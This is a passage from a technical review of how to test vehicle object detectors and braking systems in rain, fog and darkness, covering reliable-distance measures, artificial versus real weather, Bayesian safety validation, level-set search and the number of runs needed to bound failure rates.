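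To estimate that probability, Jiang and colleagues fit a spline, a smooth curve, to the scores, which gives the expected score at each distance. They then use a statistical test to divide the distances into ranges wherever the scatter around the curve changes, and give each range its own standard deviation. For example, if the expected score at 40 metres is 0.60 and the standard deviation is 0.10, the probability that a single image scores above 0.5 is 84%. The system would then count as reliable at 40 metres if *p\** is 0.5, but not if it is 0.9.

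The data are 1,231 images from the Virginia test track, showing a red car and a dummy pedestrian at distances from 4 to 250 metres in four conditions. Each condition has an image of the car about every 0.7 metres. The table gives the car's PCD in metres, averaged over many choices of *y\** and *p\**.

| Detector | Clear day | Rainy day | Rainy night, streetlights | Rainy night |
|---|---|---|---|---|
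| Deformable DETR | 105 | 57 | 5 | 4 |
| Grounding DINO | 93 | 87 | 34 | 30 |
| YOLOX | 73 | 52 | 32 | 24 |
| DyHead | 71 | 66 | 37 | 22 |
| GLIP | 60 | 43 | 34 | 37 |

Grounding DINO lost only 6 metres to rain by day, but another 57 when it was both raining and dark. GLIP lost 18 metres to rain and only 5 to darkness. A tester who measured only a clear day and a rainy night would not know whether to restrict use in rain or in darkness.

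Conventional scores such as average precision can rank detectors differently from reliable distance. On the rainy night, DyHead had a higher average precision than GLIP (14.4 against 13.3), but GLIP's reliable distance was 15 metres longer. Average precision pools all the images from 4 to 250 metres, while GLIP's scores were higher and steadier across the range.

What counts as "reliable" depends heavily on *p\**. Jiang and colleagues set both thresholds to 0.5 in their example of a safety envelope, so the detector may fall short of the required score in almost half the images at the limit. They also recommend low values of both thresholds for emergency braking, so that the car reacts early. A low *y\** makes sense, since a car can start to brake on weak evidence. But lowering *p\** does not make the car react earlier. It only allows more of the images to fail, and at a *p\** of 0.2, a distance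 can pass even if four images in five are too poor to use. For braking, a low *y\** with a high *p\** would be more sensible.

The pedestrian results may be too favourable, because the dummy wore a plastic poncho that made it easier to see. The dummy also wore the poncho in dry weather, so it should affect comparisons between conditions less than it affects the distances themselves.

### Combined weather at a simulated stop sign

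Vassilev and colleagues varied several conditions together in their stop-sign simulation. Cloud, rain, fog, and the sun's height and direction each had three levels, giving 3⁵ = 243 combinations. They simulated each combination with four degrees of obstruction, from an open view to a largely hidden sign, for a total of 972 scenes.

For the detector YOLOv8, confidence fell as fog rose from 0 to 33% and then 67% of the simulator's scale, at every degree of obstruction. Its results varied most in the thickest fog with the sun 10 degrees below the horizon, so fog and darkness together seem worse than either alone. Variation is an imperfect indicator of failure because, as Vassilev and colleagues point out, the results also vary little when all five detectors miss the sign.

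They describe in detail several combinations in which a parked ambulance hid part of the sign. The car needed an average confidence of 0.75 by the time it was 25.6 metres away.

| Weather | Distance at which confidence reached 0.75 |
|---|---|
| Clear day | about 13.5 m |
| Rainy night | about 12.5 m |
| Rainy day | 11 to 12 m |
| Cloudy night with rain and fog | 11 to 12 m |

These cases mostly show the effect of a blocked view. In the last case, which Vassilev and colleagues present as an example of compounding weather, the ambulance had already delayed recognition to 13.5 metres on a clear day, and the weather reduced that distance by only about 2 metres.

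A second set of 1,056 scenes covered more severe weather and every height of the sun. In one scene with the sun 10 degrees above the horizon, a tree partly hid the sign. Average confidence reached 0.70 at the stopping distance, rose above 0.75 at 19.6 metres, dropped again, and did not settle until about 8 metres. The sky was completely overcast, with heavy rain and fog, so this scene provides little evidence about glare from a low sun.

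Testing three levels per condition can locate a threshold only to within a third of the scale. Vassilev and colleagues acknowledge that they could not use finer steps because they tested every combination. They also warn that the simulator simplifies weather and leaves out motion blur. In both of their runs on a real road, a person stood in front of the sign, so the runs did not check the simulated weather.

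### How well artificial weather predicts real weather

Agnihotri and colleagues made the broadest comparison of artificial and real conditions. They tested segmentation models trained on the same street photographs. These models label every pixel as road, car, person and so on instead of drawing boxes. The team scored each model on artificially corrupted photographs and on real ones taken at night or in fog, rain or snow, then calculated the correlation between the two sets of scores. A correlation of 1 would mean that scores on the corrupted photographs predict scores on the real ones perfectly, and 0 would mean that they don't help predict them.

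| Artificial condition | Real condition | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Average of all 15 | All conditions | 0.76 |
| Snow | Snow | 0.87 |
| Frost | Fog | 0.68 |
| Fog | Fog | 0.35 |
| Brightness | Night | 0.27 |

Agnihotri and colleagues conclude that artificial corruptions are a reliable substitute for real ones. This is defensible for ranking models by overall robustness, but not for judging them in fog, where a correlation of 0.35 means that artificial-fog scores account for only about 12% of the variation in real-fog scores. Artificial frost predicted performance in real fog better than artificial fog did, which suggests that some of the agreement comes from general robustness rather than resemblance between the images. The brightness corruption lightens images instead of darkening them, so the low figure for night is less informative than it looks.

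Even if results on painted and real snow correlated perfectly, the thresholds could still differ. If every model tolerates twice as much painted snow as real snow, tests with painted snow will rank the models correctly but overstate each model's limit for real snow by a factor of two.

#### Fog

One improvement is to set the density of artificial fog on a physical scale. *Context-aware Bayesian Fusion for Multimodal Object Detection* (2026) uses visibilities of 30, 50 and 75 metres, and notes that recordings of real fog usually lack visibility measurements. Without them, a tester cannot match an artificial image to a real one with equally dense fog. For rain and snow, *CrowdCC* (2026), a benchmark for software that counts people in crowds, instead requires certain measures of an image's appearance to fall within the range found in real photographs. It does not check whether models rank in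 the same order in real weather.

Even when artificial fog is measured in metres of visibility and looks realistic, results in it may not carry over to real fog. *A Data Efficiency Study of Synthetic Fog for Object Detection* (Mohamed and Huang, 2026) added fog with visibilities of 50 to 300 metres to photographs from clear days. In a separate comparison, people judged this fog more realistic than an older method's 93% of the time, but detectors trained on it did no better than those trained on the older fog. Training on artificial fog with 150 metres of visibility raised a detector's average precision in that fog from 26.4 to 31.9. In real fog, the detector trained on clear images scored 6.5 and the one trained on artificial fog scored 6.3.

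This experiment was about training, so it does not directly show whether a test in artificial fog gives the wrong threshold. The real images also came from a different region, and all the scores on them were so low that a benefit might have been hard to see. Still, the gain of more than five points in artificial fog disappeared in real fog, which is a good reason not to rely on a threshold from artificial fog alone.

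A fog chamber allows a closer comparison because the tester can measure the fog and then simulate the same density. *SynFog* (2024) built one and reproduced its lights, objects and camera in software. As the fog thickened, simulating the whole process of image formation reproduced the trend in the real images' colours, but the standard fading formula did not.

Fog chambers can also replace simulation. In tests for *What happens to a ToF LiDAR in fog?* (2020), Cerema filled its chamber with fog until visibility fell to 10 metres, then let the fog thin over about ten minutes until visibility exceeded 300 metres, while instruments recorded the change. This tested the sensors in real droplets across a continuous range of visibility. *Benchmarking Image Sensors Under Adverse Weather Conditions for Autonomous Driving* (2019) compared cameras in the same chamber, in four bands of visibility between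 10 and 60 metres, with both small-droplet and large-droplet fog. But the chamber is only 30 metres long, so it cannot show whether a car would detect a pedestrian at 60 metres. A tester could use the chamber to check a simulation at short range, then use the simulation for longer distances.

#### Darkness

Artificial darkness can be much more realistic than Automold's if it includes the camera's noise. In *Making the Discrete Continuous*, Pais, Faccio and colleagues (2026) started from raw camera files, which record how much light each pixel collected. They converted the pixel values to electron counts, randomly removed some electrons as if fewer photons had arrived, and converted the result back into an image.

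The test set of real photographs had too few very dark images to reveal that the person detector fails in darkness. The detector's scores were roughly constant across all ten ranges of light, but fewer than 100 of the 9,650 people appeared at an average of less than 100 electrons per pixel. When the team darkened images of the same 500 brightly lit people step by step, average precision fell from about 30 at 1,000 electrons to 10 or less at 10 electrons, and below 3.5 electrons the detector found nobody.

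Pais and colleagues checked the method by pairing bright images of people with real dark images of people of similar size, then darkening each bright image to match its partner. The detector's scores on the darkened and real dark images were close. Darkening the pixels without adjusting the noise gave scores further from the real ones, and on several measures only the version with realistic noise was statistically indistinguishable from the real dark images.

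The check is weakest near the 3.5-electron limit, where there are hardly any real images to compare with. The stepwise series also kept the camera's amplification fixed, whereas a real camera would increase it in the dark. The limit might therefore come partly from very low pixel values, rather than from noise alone.

Evidence from another kind of camera, which counts single photons, also supports modelling the noise. In *A 3D Simulator for Passive SPAD Imaging* (2026), a network's segmentation score for unobstructed objects at 5 lux was 94.2 in simulation and 93.1 in reality. At 0.5 lux, the scores were 91.0 and 88.5, so the gap more than doubled but stayed small. In another of the paper's experiments, networks trained on simulated images were tested on real ones at 0.15 lux. Accuracy was 94% when the simulation included a full model of the sensor's noise, but 38% when it included only the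 randomness of the light itself.

### From a curve to a threshold

Once a tester has detection rates at several levels, a fitted curve can give the threshold for any requirement. Suppose a car approaches a dummy 40 times at each of five light levels:

| Illuminance | Detected in time | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 lux | 1 of 40 | 2.5% |
| 1 lux | 6 of 40 | 15% |
| 2 lux | 20 of 40 | 50% |
| 5 lux | 37 of 40 | 92.5% |
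| 10 lux | 39 of 40 | 97.5% |

An S-shaped curve, the logistic curve, often suits such data. With illuminance *E* on a logarithmic scale, it is

p(E) = 1 / (1 + (m/E)ⁿ)

where *m* is the light level at which the car detects half the dummies and *n* sets how steeply the rate rises. With *m* = 2 lux and *n* = 2.6, the curve passes within about one percentage point of all five results. Solving for the illuminance at which the rate reaches a requirement *R* gives

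E = m × (R / (1 − R))^(1/n)

The threshold is 2 lux for a detection rate of 50%, 6.2 lux for 95%, and 11.7 lux for 99%. An average of first failures usually lies near the middle of such a curve, so it makes a poor safety limit.

The 99% threshold is also the least trustworthy of the three, because it lies above the brightest level tested and depends entirely on the assumed shape of the curve. That curve approaches 100%, but many detectors miss a few objects even in perfect light. A curve that levels off at 97%, with the same *m* and *n*, also fits the 200 runs reasonably well. With that curve, the 95% threshold rises from 6.2 to 8.8 lux, and the detector never reaches 99%. The tester needs more runs in good light to tell the two curves apart.

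Additional tests are most useful at light levels near the threshold that matters. For a 95% requirement, another 40 runs at 7 lux would help more than 40 at 0.5 lux, where the car almost always fails.

### When more severe does not mean worse

Using the logistic curve means assuming that detection only gets worse as the light falls. If that is true, a tester can also find an image's first failure faster by repeatedly halving the range of levels that contains it. With 41 levels, this takes about 6 tests instead of up to 41. Pettersen and Zhu searched step by step because they did not know whether the assumption holds for detectors.

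In painted snow, the confidence of all four detectors dropped sharply at the first step, a strength of 2.5%, and then climbed back as the snow got heavier. A search that started in the middle could have missed these early failures. In painted rain, confidence fell suddenly at about 40% and again at about 60%. Because all the detectors reacted at the same points, Pettersen and Zhu attribute the drops to the program that painted the weather. The low AFFCs for snow may therefore reflect a flaw in the images.

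When a curve dips and recovers, the two measures can err in opposite directions. The AFFC records the first failure, however brief. The PCD takes the greatest distance at which the detector passes, even if it fails at a shorter one. For a car approaching a pedestrian, it would be safer to work outward from close range and stop at the first distance where the detector fails.

Dips can also have real causes. The Honda CR-V that slowed less for a dummy in white at 20 lux than at 10 may be an example, though that result could be chance. Suppose a car's high beams switch on automatically below 7 lux, and it detects 99% of dummies at 20 lux, 90% at 10 lux, 97% at 5 lux and 40% at 1 lux. If the requirement is 95%, the car passes at 20 and 5 lux but fails at 10 and 1. No single threshold describes these results, and a logistic curve would smooth over the failure at 10 lux.

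The tester should plot the raw rates before fitting a curve, and repeat the runs at any light level that looks out of place. If a dip turns out to be real, a spline can fit it, but needs data from more light levels than a logistic curve. If the maker wants a single limit for this car, it should be 20 lux until further tests show where between 20 and 10 lux detection starts to break down.

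## Searching for the boundary when conditions combine

A car may brake correctly in drizzle and correctly in low sun, yet miss a pedestrian when low sun lights up the drops on its windscreen. A tester who varies one condition and keeps the others easy never sees this failure. *AegisBench* (2026), a benchmark for detectors that look for people in aerial search-and-rescue images, varies one condition at a time in this way. This links each drop in performance to a single cause, but the paper acknowledges that a real flood at night combines several conditions.

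Combining conditions also changes the shape of the boundary. Put simply, a detector needs the product of contrast and signal-to-noise ratio to reach some minimum. Fog with visibility *V* leaves about exp(−3d/V) of an object's contrast at distance *d*, and the signal-to-noise ratio grows with the square root of the illuminance. A detector that needs E₀ lux in clear air therefore needs, in fog,

E = E₀ exp(6d/V)

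Suppose E₀ is 2 lux for a pedestrian 30 metres away.

| Visibility | Illuminance needed |
|---|---|
| Clear air | 2 lux |
| 200 m | 5 lux |
| 100 m | 12 lux |
| 50 m | 73 lux |

A tester who dims the lamps in clear air will find that the detector fails below 2 lux. Another who thickens the fog in daylight, at 10,000 lux, will find that it fails below 21 metres of visibility. Both limits are correct, but someone who relied on them alone would expect the detector to work at 10 lux and 50 metres of visibility, where it would need 73 lux. The boundary of the safe region is a curve, or a surface if there are three condition variables. The formula used for these figures leaves out the light that fog scatters into the camera, which would make the combination of dim light and fog even harder for the detector.

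Testing every point on a fine grid would trace the curve, but most of the tests would fall far from the boundary, where the result is easy to predict. A search algorithm needs fewer tests because it uses the results so far to choose the next test.

### Gaussian processes

The algorithm needs a surrogate model to choose tests well. This is a fast statistical model that predicts the results of tests not yet run. The usual choice is a Gaussian process, which assumes that similar conditions produce similar results. It gives a prediction and a standard deviation for every untested point, and the standard deviation is small close to earlier tests and large far from them.

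A formula called the kernel defines "similar". One common kernel sets the correlation between the results at two points to

k = exp(−distance/ℓ)

where the length ℓ determines how quickly the correlation fades. Take a scale on which every point starts with a prediction of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. After a single test with result *y*, the prediction at another point is *ky* and its standard deviation is √(1 − k²). At a close neighbour with k = 0.9, that gives 0.9*y* with a standard deviation of 0.44. At a distant point with k = 0.1, it gives 0.1*y* with a standard deviation of almost 1, so the test has told the tester next to nothing about that point. With more tests, the model weighs them all and allows for overlap, since two tests side by side add little more than one.

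Test results are often pass or fail, whereas a Gaussian process predicts numbers of any size. In *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems*, Moss, Kochenderfer and colleagues (2023) therefore fit a Gaussian process to the log-odds of failure, ln(f/(1 − f)), where *f* is the probability of failure. Log-odds can take any value, and the logistic curve converts them back into probabilities between 0 and 1. Before the first test, the predicted log-odds are 0 everywhere, which means a failure probability of one half.

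### Bayesian safety validation, step by step

Moss and colleagues' method, which is built on this model, treats the system as a black box, so the tester needs to run it but not see inside it. The tester must also supply an operational model *p(x)*, which gives how often each combination of conditions *x* occurs in use. In the formulas below, *f(x)* is the predicted failure probability, *σ(x)* is the predictive model's standard deviation, *t* is the current round number and *α* is a constant. "Arg max" means the point where the expression is largest.

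1. Explore where the model is most uncertain: x₁ = arg max σ(x) p(x)^(1/αt).
2. Refine the boundary: x₂ = arg max [f(x)(1 − f(x)) + λσ(x)] p(x)^(1/αt). The product f(1 − f) peaks where *f* is one half. The constant λ, which Moss and colleagues set to 0.1, adds a little weight for uncertainty.
3. Sample a likely failure: draw x₃ at random with probability proportional to h(x)p(x), where *h* is 1 if f(x) + λσ(x) is at least 0.5, and otherwise 0.
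4. Run the real system at all three points, add the results to the data and refit the model.
5. Start the next round, and stop when the budget runs out.

The exponent 1/αt moves the search from common conditions to rare ones. If one combination is 100 times as common as another and α is 1, it counts 100 times as much in the first round but only 1.6 times as much in the tenth.

At the end, the surrogate model gives an estimate of the overall failure probability:

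P = Σ p(xᵢ)g(xᵢ) / Σ p(xᵢ)

Here *g* is 1 where the predicted failure probability is at least 0.5 and 0 elsewhere, and the sums run over a fine grid. Moss and colleagues use 500 × 500 points for two variables. Running a simulator at all 250,000 points could take months, but evaluating the surrogate model at them takes very little time.

This version assumes that the same conditions always give the same result. That may hold in a simulator that repeats a scene exactly, but not on a track, where a car can pass at 10 lux in one run and fail in the next. For such systems, Moss and colleagues also draw the points of the first two steps at random, and then use only the real results:

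P = Σ wᵢyᵢ / Σ wᵢ

The result *y* is 1 for a failure and 0 for a pass. Its weight *w* is how often the conditions occur in use, divided by the probability that the search picked them. If the search picks conditions ten times as often as they occur in use, a failure under those conditions counts as a tenth of a failure.

### A small example

The test results and frequencies in this example are invented. A tester wants to know where a braking system fails across three light levels and three visibility levels. The percentages show how often each combination occurs in use.

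| Illuminance | Visibility 50 m | Visibility 150 m | Visibility 450 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 lux | fail (2%) | untested (6%) | fail (12%) |
| 10 lux | untested (3%) | untested (9%) | pass (18%) |
| 100 lux | pass (5%) | untested (15%) | pass (30%) |

To fit the Gaussian process, the tester sets the correlation between neighbouring combinations to 0.61. The tester enters a failure as a probability of 0.95 and a pass as 0.05, because probabilities of 1 and 0 have infinite log-odds. The search is in its second round and α is 1, so the formulas use the square root of each frequency.

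| Untested combination | Predicted failure probability | Standard deviation | Exploration score | Boundary score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 lux, 150 m | 0.86 | 0.67 | 0.16 | 0.046 |
| 10 lux, 50 m | 0.45 | 0.67 | 0.12 | 0.055 |
| 10 lux, 150 m | 0.29 | 0.68 | 0.20 | 0.082 |
| 100 lux, 150 m | 0.07 | 0.67 | 0.26 | 0.053 |

Exploration selects 100 lux and 150 metres. The model predicts a pass there, but it is about equally uncertain about all four combinations, and this one is the most common. Boundary refinement selects 10 lux and 150 metres. The predicted chance of failure is closer to 50% at 10 lux and 50 metres, but that combination is only a third as common. The third test is drawn at random from the two untested combinations that count as likely failures, which are 1 lux with 150 metres and 10 lux with 50 metres. The second barely qualifies, and the first is twice as likely to be drawn.

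Suppose the tester runs the three favoured tests, and the system passes at 100 lux and 10 lux but fails at 1 lux. After refitting, the surrogate model gives the last untested combination, 10 lux and 50 metres, a failure probability of 0.33, so it counts as a pass. The estimated overall failure probability is then 2% + 6% + 12% = 20%. The tester tries the combination anyway, the system fails, and the overall estimate rises to 23%. Results from neighbouring combinations had made the model's prediction too low, because the effect of fog grows steeply between 150 and 50 metres.

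With only nine combinations, the tester could have run them all. The method is useful when light and visibility vary continuously and a few hundred tests must replace many thousands.

### The runway detector

Moss and colleagues at Stanford University and the aviation company Xwing applied the method to a prototype neural network that finds the runway in images from a forward-facing camera. An autonomous cargo aircraft would use the network to work out its position during landing. The images came from the flight simulator X-Plane.

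The search varied two geometric quantities and counted a missed detection as a failure. The glide slope, which is the angle of the path down to the runway, ranged from 1 to 7 degrees, and the distance to the runway ranged from 0.1 to 4 nautical miles (0.2 to 7.4 kilometres). The search did not vary darkness, fog or rain, so the case is evidence that the method works on an image-based detector, but not of how well this detector performs in those conditions.

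In the operational model, glide slopes followed a bell curve around 3 degrees with a standard deviation of 0.5 degrees, and short distances, where detecting the runway matters most, had more weight. The search ran 999 tests over 333 rounds and found 571 failures, which formed several separate regions. The estimated failure probability settled at 0.0058, or about 1 in 170, after a little over 400 tests.

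Drawing 999 approaches at random from the operational model would have produced about 6 failures. That would be enough for a rough estimate of the failure probability, but too few to outline several failure regions, and an engineer needs to know where the network fails in order to repair it. The 57% failure rate among the search's tests measures how well the search found failures, not how often the detector would fail in use.

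The 0.0058 figure is the chance of a missed detection at one randomly drawn angle and distance, not the risk per landing. An aircraft passes through many distances as it descends, so more than 1 approach in 170 may pass through a failure region. The network may also detect the runway again a moment later.

Nobody knows the true boundary for the runway detector, so Moss and colleagues checked the method's accuracy on mathematical functions with known failure regions. On a function with two separate square regions, its estimate after 999 tests was off by less than 1%. Evenly spread or random tests, fitted with the same kind of surrogate model, were off by 17 to 27%. On a function with three rounded regions, the method was off by 0.1% and a plain grid by only 0.3%. The search's advantage therefore depends on the shape and likelihood of the failure regions, which a tester doesn't know in advance.

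They also switched off parts of the method, using the two squares and only 90 tests. With boundary refinement alone, 41% of tests were failures, but the estimate of the failure probability was off by 94% because the method kept refining one region and neglected the other. With exploration alone, the estimate was off by 4.4%, compared with 3.6% for the full method, but only 4% of tests were failures, compared with 30% for the full method. A tester who only wants the overall failure probability could therefore use exploration alone and lose little accuracy. The other two steps mainly help to find and map the failures.

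### Mapping where a system meets its requirement

If a system always passes or always fails in given conditions, the tester can reasonably draw the boundary where the predicted failure probability is one half. That threshold is far too lenient for an operating envelope that allows 5 missed pedestrians in 100. The tester then needs to find the region where the detection rate exceeds 95%. Finding such a region with few measurements is called level-set estimation.

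Zanette, Zhang and Kochenderfer (2018), in *Robust Super-Level Set Estimation using Gaussian Processes*, accept a point only if

μ − βσ > threshold

where μ is the predicted value and σ its standard deviation. With β = 1.96, the model gives the point at least a 97.5% chance of exceeding the threshold. A combination with a predicted detection rate of 97% and a standard deviation of 2 percentage points fails this rule, because 97 − 3.9 is 93.1. With a standard deviation of 0.5 points it passes, at 96.0. This suits an operating envelope because a lack of tests keeps a combination out, even if the best guess is favourable.

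A popular rule for choosing the next test, called Straddle, dates from 2005. It picks the point with the largest value of 1.96σ − |μ − threshold|, where μ is the predicted result and σ is the standard deviation of that prediction. For a threshold of 95%, a point predicted at 93% with a standard deviation of 3 scores 3.9. A point predicted at 80% with a standard deviation of 10 scores 4.6, so it is tested first, although its prediction is much further from the threshold. Zanette and colleagues instead choose the test they expect to add most to the accepted region, with a small bonus for uncertainty so that the search can't get stuck.

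Unlike Bayesian safety validation, these rules ignore how common each condition is. They are therefore better suited to setting a limit that must hold wherever the car goes, but less suited to estimating how often a fleet will fail.

A search can also combine the two aims. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) describes one that applies Straddle to pass-or-fail results, adds occasional random tests, and then concentrates further samples on the suspected failure region. In one example, the error of the resulting probability estimate fell roughly in inverse proportion to the number of samples, so ten times as many samples cut it to about a tenth. Plain random sampling would cut it to about a third.

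The size of an accepted region can serve as a measure of robustness, with a larger region meaning a more robust design. *System-Level Analysis of Module Uncertainty Quantification in the Autonomy Pipeline* (Deglurkar, Shen and colleagues, 2024) uses level-set estimation to find all the input errors that a driving system can tolerate, and does the same for software that detects obstructed runways. For light, this measure depends heavily on the scale. On a linear axis from 0 to 100,000 lux, everything darker than 100 lux takes up a thousandth of the length, so failing all night would barely reduce a system's score.

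### Choosing what counts as failure

A search that uses a bad definition of failure can report the wrong cases. In *Beyond Infraction Scores*, Bulat, Ardelean and Kirby (2026) tested seven driving programs in a simulator, varying one measured factor at a time. In one series, two parked cars left a gap that narrowed over 12 steps from 3.64 metres to nothing. The standard driving score rewards progress along the route and deducts points for collisions. At the four widths too narrow to pass, one program made contact and pushed through every time, averaging 52.2. The three programs that always stopped averaged between 37.8 and 40.6. A search for low scores would have reported these correct stops as the worst failures.

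Bulat and colleagues estimate two curves for each program: the probability that it attempts a gap and the probability that it gets through without contact. The boundary on each curve is where the probability crosses one half. They also label each gap as passable or blocked from its measured width, so stopping is correct at a blocked gap and wrong at a passable one. They vary widths and time gaps rather than weather, and because they test one factor at a time, they can't find failures that occur only when two factors combine. But when engineers have to explain a single limit to others, a curve like this is much easier to read than a surface in five variables.

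### Many variables

The boundary gets harder to map with every variable added. Bachoc, Cesari and Gerchinovitz (2021), in *The Sample Complexity of Level Set Approximation*, proved that in the worst case the number of tests grows as

1/ε^(d/β)

where ε is the error the tester will accept, *d* the number of variables and β (here a different quantity from the β above) a measure of smoothness, at most 2. With ε = 0.1 and β = 1, that is on the order of 100 tests for two variables and 100,000 for five. Smoother behaviour helps a great deal. With β = 2, five variables need only about 300.

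Selection rules also become less effective with many variables, because almost every point is far from all earlier tests and the uncertainty is about equally high everywhere. Ngo, Phan Trong and colleagues (2026), in *High-dimensional Level Set Estimation with Trust Regions and Double Acquisition Functions*, found that Straddle then often does little better than random choice. Their alternative keeps a set of small search regions, moves each towards the predicted boundary and replaces those that turn out not to contain any of it. It matched or beat the other methods on most of eight problems with 10 to 1,000 variables. The problems were mathematical functions and engineering designs such as car bodies, so it is not yet known whether the gain carries over to detectors in bad weather.

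*AutoODD* (2025) describes a related difficulty: when there are many variables, a Gaussian process may identify several equally promising directions to search. The paper favours having a large language model suggest new scenarios while the Gaussian process tracks coverage and locates failures. This might also add conditions that nobody had listed, though the suggestions may still miss dangerous ones.

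For most test programmes, searching over fewer variables is more practical. Vassilev and colleagues did this by hand in their stop-sign simulation, checking how each pair of variables affected the results of the first set of scenes before choosing finer steps for the second. Testers should screen variables in combination, as they did. If drizzle is harmless except in low sun, screening one variable at a time would discard drizzle before the search began.

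### Abrupt and separate failure regions

Gaussian processes tend to smooth over sudden changes. If a car's high beams switch on at 7 lux, its detection distance might jump from 25 to 45 metres, but the surrogate model will show a gradual rise. In *Efficient regime boundary detection in discontinuous simulation models*, Betti, Chatzi and Tiso (2026) argue for handling such cases by ignoring the size of the output and training a support vector machine, a type of classifier, to separate passes from failures. In a simulation of a ball rolling over a hill between two wells, with three variables and 250 tests, classifiers located the boundary more accurately than a Gaussian process guided by Straddle. The gap was larger in a genetic model with four variables.

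These results are evidence against fitting a Gaussian process to a quantity that jumps, such as detection distance. They are weaker evidence against Bayesian safety validation, which already works with passes and failures. On the two squares, which have perfectly sharp edges, that method's surrogate model was correct almost everywhere after 999 tests.

Separate failure regions are a more serious problem. Betti and colleagues acknowledge that their method refines a boundary it has already found and has no clear way to discover another. If a second failure region takes up 1% of the space, 100 random tests have a 37% chance of missing it, and a search that has settled on the first region may never test the second. *Two-stage Design for Failure Probability Estimation with Gaussian Process Surrogates* (2024) warns that a small number of tests can miss failure regions altogether, even when the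 tests are evenly spread.

*Coverage Aware Active Evaluation for Failure Discovery with Paired Systems* (2026) groups known points into clusters and assigns every candidate a probability of belonging to none of them. This probability is 1/(W + 1), where *W* measures how close the candidate is to the existing clusters. It is about one half at the centre of an isolated cluster and approaches 1 far from all clusters, which steers the search towards unexplored conditions. No such rule can prove that every failure has been found, but a tester can reduce the risk of missing some by reserving a fixed share of the budget, perhaps a fifth, for points chosen without regard to earlier results.

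### The assumed frequencies and the simulator

The estimated failure probability depends on the operational model as much as on the tests. Suppose a runway detector fails at every glide slope above 4.2 degrees. If slopes follow a bell curve around 3 degrees with a standard deviation of 0.5, the detector fails on 0.8% of approaches. With a standard deviation of 0.6, it fails on 2.3%, nearly three times as often, although the detector and its boundary are the same. Moss and colleagues say their figures depend largely on the choice of operational model, and recommend learning the frequencies from recorded flights.

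Conditions such as darkness and fog tend to occur together, so multiplying their separate frequencies can be misleading. If a car spends 10% of its time in darkness and 2% in fog, treating the two as independent gives 0.2% of its time in dark fog. If half of all fog occurs in darkness, the true share is 1%, and a failure that occurs only when both are present is five times as common as the tester thinks. The operational model should therefore include measured frequencies of combinations as well as of single conditions. The boundary does not depend on these frequencies, so a tester who doubts them can still use the map.

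However, the map is only as accurate as the simulator, and simulated fog and darkness can differ considerably from real conditions. Simulator errors are especially harmful in an adaptive search because the algorithm will use its tests to refine a boundary in the wrong place. Moss and colleagues suggest flying some of the approaches that are safe to fly and comparing the detector's real and simulated output. For a car, testers could take a dozen combinations from both sides of the predicted curve and repeat them on a track with a dummy. If the car hits the dummy at points that the surrogate model marks as safe, they should correct the simulator before running the search again.

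## How many tests each condition needs

A search algorithm can choose which conditions to test. But before placing a cell inside the operating envelope, a tester has to repeat the run in that cell enough times to rule out a failure rate above the requirement.

### What a clean record proves

Suppose a car fails in a fraction *f* of runs in one cell, and the runs are independent, meaning that the result of one does not change the odds in the next. The car passes a single run with probability 1 − *f*, and *n* runs in a row with probability (1 − f)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the failure rate at which a clean record would have had only a 5% chance:

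(1 − f)ⁿ = 0.05, so f = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Runs without a failure | 95% upper limit on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 2 | 78% |
| 3 | 63% |
| 5 | 45% |
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 59 | just under 5% |
| 299 | just under 1% |

Two clean runs cannot rule out a 78% failure rate, though the car probably fails far less often than that. For a single best guess, *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) treats every failure rate as equally likely before testing, then updates on the results. The estimate is (failures + 1)/(runs + 2), or 25% after two clean runs and about 2% after fifty.

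A single failure increases the number of runs needed by more than half. To show a failure rate below 5%, a tester needs 59 runs with no failures or 93 with one. For a rate below 1%, the tester needs 299 or 473. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) finds the same pattern with Bayesian methods: the longer the clean record before a failure, the more clean results an assessor needs to regain the lost confidence.

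The tester should also decide before starting whether the test can be extended. Someone who plans 299 runs, sees one failure and then continues to 473 gives the car two chances to pass. A car that fails in exactly 1% of runs would pass 7.6% of the time instead of 5%.

### What two or three runs can show

Kidd and Spivey ran the Subaru Forester 53 times across 26 conditions, or about twice in each. It collided once, so the upper limit on its average failure rate across those conditions is about 9%. For any one condition with two runs and no collision, the limit is still 78%. ADAC's two or three runs per scenario in the weather hall provide no stronger evidence.

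A short series of tests is much better at exposing bad conditions than at confirming good ones. A car with a 5% failure rate has only a 1 in 400 chance of failing two tests in a row, so two collisions in a row are enough to place a condition outside an envelope that allows a 5% failure rate. This supports Kidd and Spivey's rule of stopping after two clear failures.

Mixed results are the hardest to interpret. The Honda Accord's three collisions in AAA's five night runs with ordinary clothing are consistent with any true failure rate from about 15% to 95%. The car avoided a collision in two of its ten night runs, both with ordinary clothing. If high-visibility clothing made no difference, both successes would fall in the ordinary-clothing runs 22% of the time by chance.

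Testers can learn more from a few runs by measuring the margin, such as the distance left between the car and the dummy. By day, with ordinary clothing, the Accord stopped between 2.4 and 2.9 metres from the dummy in all five runs, with a standard deviation of only 0.2 metres. At night, the Tesla's four successes left 0.26 to 0.46 metres. All these runs count as passes, but small variations in speed or grip could turn the Tesla's into collisions. Sudden failures don't show up in margins, though. The Accord did not react at all in two of its night runs, and nobody could have predicted that from its consistent stops by day.

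### Sharing evidence between cells

A grid of six light levels, five rainfall rates and four visibility bands has 120 cells. At 299 runs per cell, testing them all takes 35,880 runs, or 249 days around the clock at ten minutes per run, if the car never fails. A car that fails once in 1,000 runs would fail at least once in about 31 of the cells, and each of those would need at least 174 more runs.

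A regression reduces the number of tests needed by using results from one cell to help estimate failure rates in others. The simplest version assumes that each light level, rainfall rate and visibility band shifts the log-odds of failure by a fixed amount, whatever the other conditions. The tester then estimates 13 numbers (a starting value and 5 + 4 + 3 shifts) instead of 120 separate rates, and every run in the dark helps estimate the effect of darkness in all weathers.

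Suppose a detector misses 2% of pedestrians in dry daylight, 10% on dry nights and 6% in rain by day. Darkness multiplies the odds of a miss by 5.4 in dry weather. The model applies the same factor in rain, so it predicts a 26% miss rate for untested rainy nights. If reflections from the wet road push the true rate to 60%, a few runs may not reveal the error. Even if 26% were correct, three or more misses in five runs would occur about 11% of the time.

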